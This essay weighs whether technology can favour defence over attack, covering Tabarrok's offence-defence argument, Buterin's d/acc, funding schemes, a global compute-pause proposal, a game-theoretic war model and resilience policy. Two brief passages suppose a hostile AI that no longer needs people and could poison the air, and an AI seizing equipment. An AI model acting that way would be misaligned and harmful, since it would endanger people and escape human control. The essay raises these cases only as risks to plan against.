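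The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a hundred times higher than the one Biden set for biological models, so a small specialised model could fall well below it and still be dangerous.

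## Can technology be steered towards defence?

Speeding up defensive technology makes sense only if technology can shift the balance between offence and defence. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes" (2023) that this balance seldom shifts much, even during technological revolutions.

He drew on three records. The share of people killed in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies replaced swords and horses with tanks and aircraft. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware never threatened a large part of the internet economy. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

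Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold what he conquers, and a hacker needs secure computers. A technology that makes attack easier also makes the attacker easier to attack, so it may have much less effect on who wins than people expect.

### What the record can show

Deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence, as *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out. In theory, wars are more common when attack is easy but last longer when defence is easy. Defenders had a great advantage in the First World War, and millions died. A shift in either direction could therefore raise or lower the death rate.

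The essay suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four groups could have controlled 100,000 years ago. The increase may mean conquest has become easier, but it also reflects better ships, roads and administration.

The graph of war deaths also makes changes in the death rate look smaller than they are, because it has a logarithmic scale, on which each step up means ten times as many deaths. The rate mostly moves between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. With today's population, that range would be about 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year.

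The worst wars have come to kill a larger share of the world's population. According to the essay, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, but several in each century since have. One reader replied that wars may just have become larger. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's people but hardly affected the world total, whereas the world wars drew in many countries at once. This is a good objection to blaming weapons alone, but it doesn't make the worst case less worrying.

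A temporary swing towards offence can also have permanent results. A conquered people gains nothing if defence recovers its advantage a century later. The historical record can only contain swings that people survived, because nobody would be left to record one that killed everyone.

Computing may have shifted a long way towards defence without the shift showing in the record of losses. During the Second World War, Allied codebreakers could read German messages. The invention of public-key encryption in the 1970s later let strangers exchange secrets online without meeting first, and banks and shops moved much of their business to the internet. Without that encryption, they would have done less business online, so losses as a share of online business might have been just as low. However, Tabarrok also says that American military spending on computer security grew by about 4% a year from 1980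 to 2020, or nearly fivefold. If defenders have to keep spending more to hold losses steady, the balance may have shifted towards attack.

The record of biological attacks is too short to be reassuring. If cheap sequencing had given attackers a 10% chance of a major success each year for ten years, there would still be about a one in three chance that no such attack had happened. Reading a genome is also much easier than making a working pathogen, so the price of sequencing is a weak guide to the cost of an attack.

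Tabarrok's evidence is a good reason to doubt that every powerful new technology will upset the balance between attack and defence for long. It is much less informative about particular contests, where the balance can shift quickly, as it did between Ukraine's interceptor drones and Russia's attack drones. His explanation also fits states much better than terrorists with no territory to hold. The reply extends this point to a hostile AI that no longer needed people to maintain it. Such an AI could poison the air without needing to defend itself against the same weapon.

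### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in 2002. His idea was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford distinguished three kinds of technology worth speeding up:

- Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, such as a DNA-synthesis machine that refuses to make known pathogens.
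- Defensive technologies limit the harm from its misuse, such as respirators.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, such as a way of making vaccines without growing a dangerous virus.

The order in which technologies arrive matters because people are exposed to a danger until the defence against it arrives. Suppose a dangerous tool arrives in year 10 and an effective defence in year 15, with a 4% chance of catastrophe in each year between, or about 18% in total. Bringing the defence forward or delaying the tool by five years would remove that risk.

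Speeding up everything can help too. If both technologies arrive in half the time, the gap shrinks to two and a half years and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 10%. But AI may speed up design much more than trials or factory building. If the tool arrives in year 5 and the defence only in year 13, the chance rises to 28%.

Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, focuses on developing defences sooner. He introduced the idea in November 2023 and developed it a year later. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that a technology should make defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to a central authority. The approach covers sturdier infrastructure, protection against disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge what is true.

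He gives a reason for each part of the idea. If people speed up technology without favouring defence, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent power by offering protection. If they build defences under central control, the central authority can become the danger. If they try to stop technical progress, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He admits that slowing down can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons.

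### Recognising a defensive technology in advance

Buterin wants tools that are better for building and protecting than for destroying, but this goal gives a funder little help in judging a particular tool. A more practical test is to imagine that attackers and defenders both have the tool and ask what each can now do. An air filter in every building gives an attacker almost nothing. Whether a vulnerability scanner favours defenders depends on how quickly owners can patch the flaws it finds.

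Whether a tool favours defence can change when people use it differently or gain access to it at a different time, so funders need to check again after they have paid for it. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, recommends rewarding tools that have already proved their defensive value. This suits software that is attacked every day, but it is much less useful for a respirator stockpile that may go unused for twenty years. Trials before an emergency are a better test for stockpiles.

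### Who would pay

Companies tend to spend too little on defence because much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a break-in would cost a software supplier $1 million and its customers $9 million, and a security measure cuts the annual chance of a break-in by ten percentage points. The measure is worth $1 million a year to the supplier and customers combined, but only $100,000 to the supplier.

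Making the supplier pay for its customers' losses would close this gap, and Buterin favours legal liability partly for that reason. For harm involving AI, he would start with the people who use a system, then add the companies that offer or build it, since many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and causes great harm, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. Such liability would work best for large companies that can afford damages and fix the problem, while a small water company with an old pump controller may be unable to do either.

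Liability does not fund free tools. Buterin helped to develop quadratic funding, in which a sponsor adds money to small donations. In its simplest form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred $1 donations receives $10,000, while a project with one $100 donation receives $100. The method rewards broad support, but Buterin acknowledges the common criticism that it becomes a popularity contest, in which software that works unseen inside other programs gets little or nothing.

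His newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then estimate the answers for all the other pairs, and the organisers give most weight to the models that best match the jurors. He prefers comparisons because people are bad at valuing things in isolation. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them.

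Deep funding could direct money to neglected software, since it traces which projects depend on which. It doesn't solve the problem of buying respirators for vital workers. The need for them is already clear, but they would cost about $400 million, and only governments are likely to buy protection on that scale.

### What people have funded and built

In January 2025 Buterin listed several signs of progress. Researchers were developing open-source vaccines, more people recognised the value of clean indoor air, and the social network X had a successful system for adding corrections to posts. But he noted that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

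Investors had also begun to use the idea. In 2024 the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive companies, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The programme paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. The cost of the respirators equals 1,600 such investments.

Money remains scarce for tools that don't make a profit. Owocki (2026) wrote in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that d/acc "has a funding problem". Gitcoin, which he founded, lists the encryption library OpenSSL and the protocol behind the messaging app Signal among the security tools that have historically been underfunded relative to their importance. Gitcoin's *d/acc Market Map* catalogues systems already in use, from biosecurity to tools for group decisions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks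 from technology, wants people to build technologies for resilience even when a quick profit is not assured.

Some of the largest defensive projects, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, come from AI companies. The Course Correct notes that OpenAI describes its Rosalind Biodefense project as an effort to "advance defensive acceleration in biology". These projects could do a lot for defence, but they are far from the decentralisation Buterin wants, because a company decides who can take part. The defensive part of his proposal seems to be spreading faster than the democratic part.

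### If there is not enough time

Buterin finds one criticism of d/acc especially compelling, which is that there may be no time to build the defences if AI reaches human level within three years and becomes superintelligent three years later. In that case, people would also have to slow the dangerous technology.

His first answer is liability, which encourages everyone to improve their defences without requiring lawmakers to predict the technology. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would cover all such chips at once, so nobody could approve one country's machines while stopping another's.

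This fits awkwardly with a philosophy of decentralisation, since any one of the three bodies could stop every industrial AI chip in the world. Treating all countries alike reduces the danger of favouritism but not of a mistake. The pause's effect would also be temporary. Pilz and colleagues' figures for image recognition imply that better chips and algorithms could make up for a tenfold cut in computing power in less than two years. Buterin accepts that both liability and the pause are stopgaps, and expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do now.

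### When defences help an attacker

Some defences make their owner more willing to attack. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. If the other fires all its missiles, 900 get through and the shield hardly matters. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 100. The shield is therefore most useful if its owner attacks first, and the other side may be tempted to strike before the shield is finished. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972.

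The Course Correct uses missile defence to argue against "naive defensive acceleration", its term for the belief that innovation alone can give defence the advantage. Unlike missile defence, a respirator does not help a government destroy a rival's weapons. But it could still make a government less afraid that its own biological weapon would spread back to its people, as the walls did for Stateground in the essay's example.

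Sharing the defence widely addresses part of this problem. If everyone has the vaccine, an attacker cannot protect his own people while leaving his victims exposed. Open designs therefore have a security benefit as well as the political one that Buterin stresses. They help less with expensive equipment, since poor countries may have the plans for a filter but not the money to build it.

A defence can also move the danger elsewhere, as happened when Ukraine protected its largest transformers. The Course Correct tries to measure such effects by averaging the combined ratios of several conflicts. In its hypothetical example, walls change one conflict's combined ratio to 3:1, in favour of defence, but change another's to 1:50, in favour of attack. The geometric mean of the two is about 1:4, so the system as a whole favours attack.

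That average gives a border war and a pandemic the same weight, which is hard to justify. The essay calls the choice of method an open question and suggests weighting each conflict by the harm it could cause. A planner would do better to list the worst attacks that a new defence might encourage than to rely on any single average.

### Diplomacy and institutions

More broadly, The Course Correct criticises people worried about catastrophe for putting too much faith in technology and too little in politics. It holds that peace between states comes more from statecraft than from innovation. Making an alliance, investigating a threat or disarming an enemy may protect a country more than another defensive technology would. The essay warns of a "cult of the defensive", the reverse of the cult of the offensive before 1914.

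This criticism is persuasive for rival states but much weaker for lone attackers, who do not sign treaties. Even between states, diplomacy can fail badly without inspection. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Still, agreements have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, which no defensive tool could have done. The essay accepts that some defensive acceleration is very promising, particularly against biological threats, if people plan its use carefully.

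Buterin is more suspicious of institutions. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne, and he thinks the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe is a military, which safety laws would probably exempt. Both concerns are reasonable, but institutions are still needed to test the filters, store them and get them to hospitals.

### Why a partial advantage may be worst

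Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that a shift towards defence does not always make states better off. In their model, states are best off when defence has a strong advantage, worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, and somewhere in between when attack has a very strong advantage.

The model has two identical states. Each has resources worth 1 in every period and spends *a* of them on arms. They share disputed issues worth *g*. A state that wins a war takes all of *g*, gains territory worth *v* in each later period and pays a continuing cost *c*. The loser disappears. The weight *d*, between 0 and 1, shows how much a state values the next period compared with the present one. If *p* is a state's chance of winning, its expected payoffs in the simplest version are

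Peace = (1 − a + g/2) / (1 − d)

War = 1 − a + p × (g − c + d × (1 + v)) / (1 − d)

The table uses invented figures to illustrate the pattern, with *g* at 0.4, *v* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.9. In both wars, the two states attack at once and each has an even chance of winning.

| Situation | Arms (*a*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Expected payoff for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence, peace | 0.05 | none | 11.5 |
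| Evenly matched, armed peace | 0.5 | none | 7.0 |
| Evenly matched, war | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.75 |
| Very strong attack, war | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.05 |

When defence is strong, two rival states can each deter an attack with a small army. As attack gets easier, both need larger armies to keep the peace, which leaves less money for everything else. An extra division matters most when attack and defence are evenly matched, because it can decide the war. When attack is very strong, moving first matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states spend less on arms. They also spend less because wars are shorter and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against.

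In the last row, each state would get 10 if both stayed at peace and had the same armies. But a state with a 90% chance of winning by striking first could expect 15.65, so peace does not hold.

Bressler and colleagues find historical examples in Japan and China. From about 1467 to 1600, Japanese warlords could not easily conquer and hold large areas, and the country suffered a long civil war. Better military organisation and new technology then made unification possible, and a long peace followed. In China, the ruler of Qin ended an earlier period of warring states with a nine-year campaign.

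They advise caution because leaders often expect a quick victory and get a long war, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They also note that uniting by agreement is better than conquest. The model's average can be misleading too, because the 9.05 in the last row is midway between 17.3 for the winner and 0.8 for a loser that no longer exists.

If the model is right, a defensive technology could make matters worse by moving two rivals from a very strong advantage for attack to a moderate one. This danger is smaller between states with secure nuclear weapons, because in the model nobody attacks if the cost of war exceeds g/2 + d × (v + a), even when victory is certain. With an *a* of 0.2 and the other figures above, that limit is 0.83, and the cost of a nuclear war would surely be higher.

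The upward part of the curve probably doesn't apply to lone attackers, because a terrorist who releases a pathogen does not unite two countries or end an arms race. His success leaves other would-be attackers just as able to attack, and may encourage them. Making attack easier for such people only increases the harm, so a step towards defence is very likely to help.

### Resilience as a policy

Resilience is the ability to keep essential services going during an attack and restore them afterwards. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. In November they announced STABL, a research organisation to study how institutions can adapt.

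They expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available. Society therefore needs protection that still works if a model does something harmful or someone misuses it, as well as efforts to make the models safe. They reject both the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the view that society should preserve its institutions as they are. In their account, people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, which limits how quickly AI can have effects. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

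Most experts in a 2026 survey wanted a coordinated system of resilience led by institutions, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*. A survey of opinion cannot show how much resilience would reduce the danger. Neglect of resilience is also hard to measure, because hospital batteries, temporary bridges and backup records come out of different budgets.

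Resilience has a practical advantage over d/acc, because planners don't have to predict which technologies will favour attack. A spare transformer is useful after a missile strike, a cyberattack or a storm. Resilience also seldom frightens neighbouring countries, though large bomb shelters might if they looked like preparation for war. But resilience can't replace prevention when the harm is irreversible.

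Slow institutions are also more dangerous for defenders than Kapoor and colleagues' argument may suggest. AI and commercial services may weaken the obstacles attackers face, such as a lack of laboratory skill, faster than a government can reform its procedures.

Medicine is Kapoor and colleagues' best example. They go beyond the common observation that AI may design drugs quickly but clinical trials will still take years, and ask how testing could become faster. This is the right question for vaccines, since testing was the longest stage for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Before the next outbreak, governments could agree on trial designs, hospitals and rules for sharing samples. That would speed up defence without helping an attacker, who doesn't need to run a trial.
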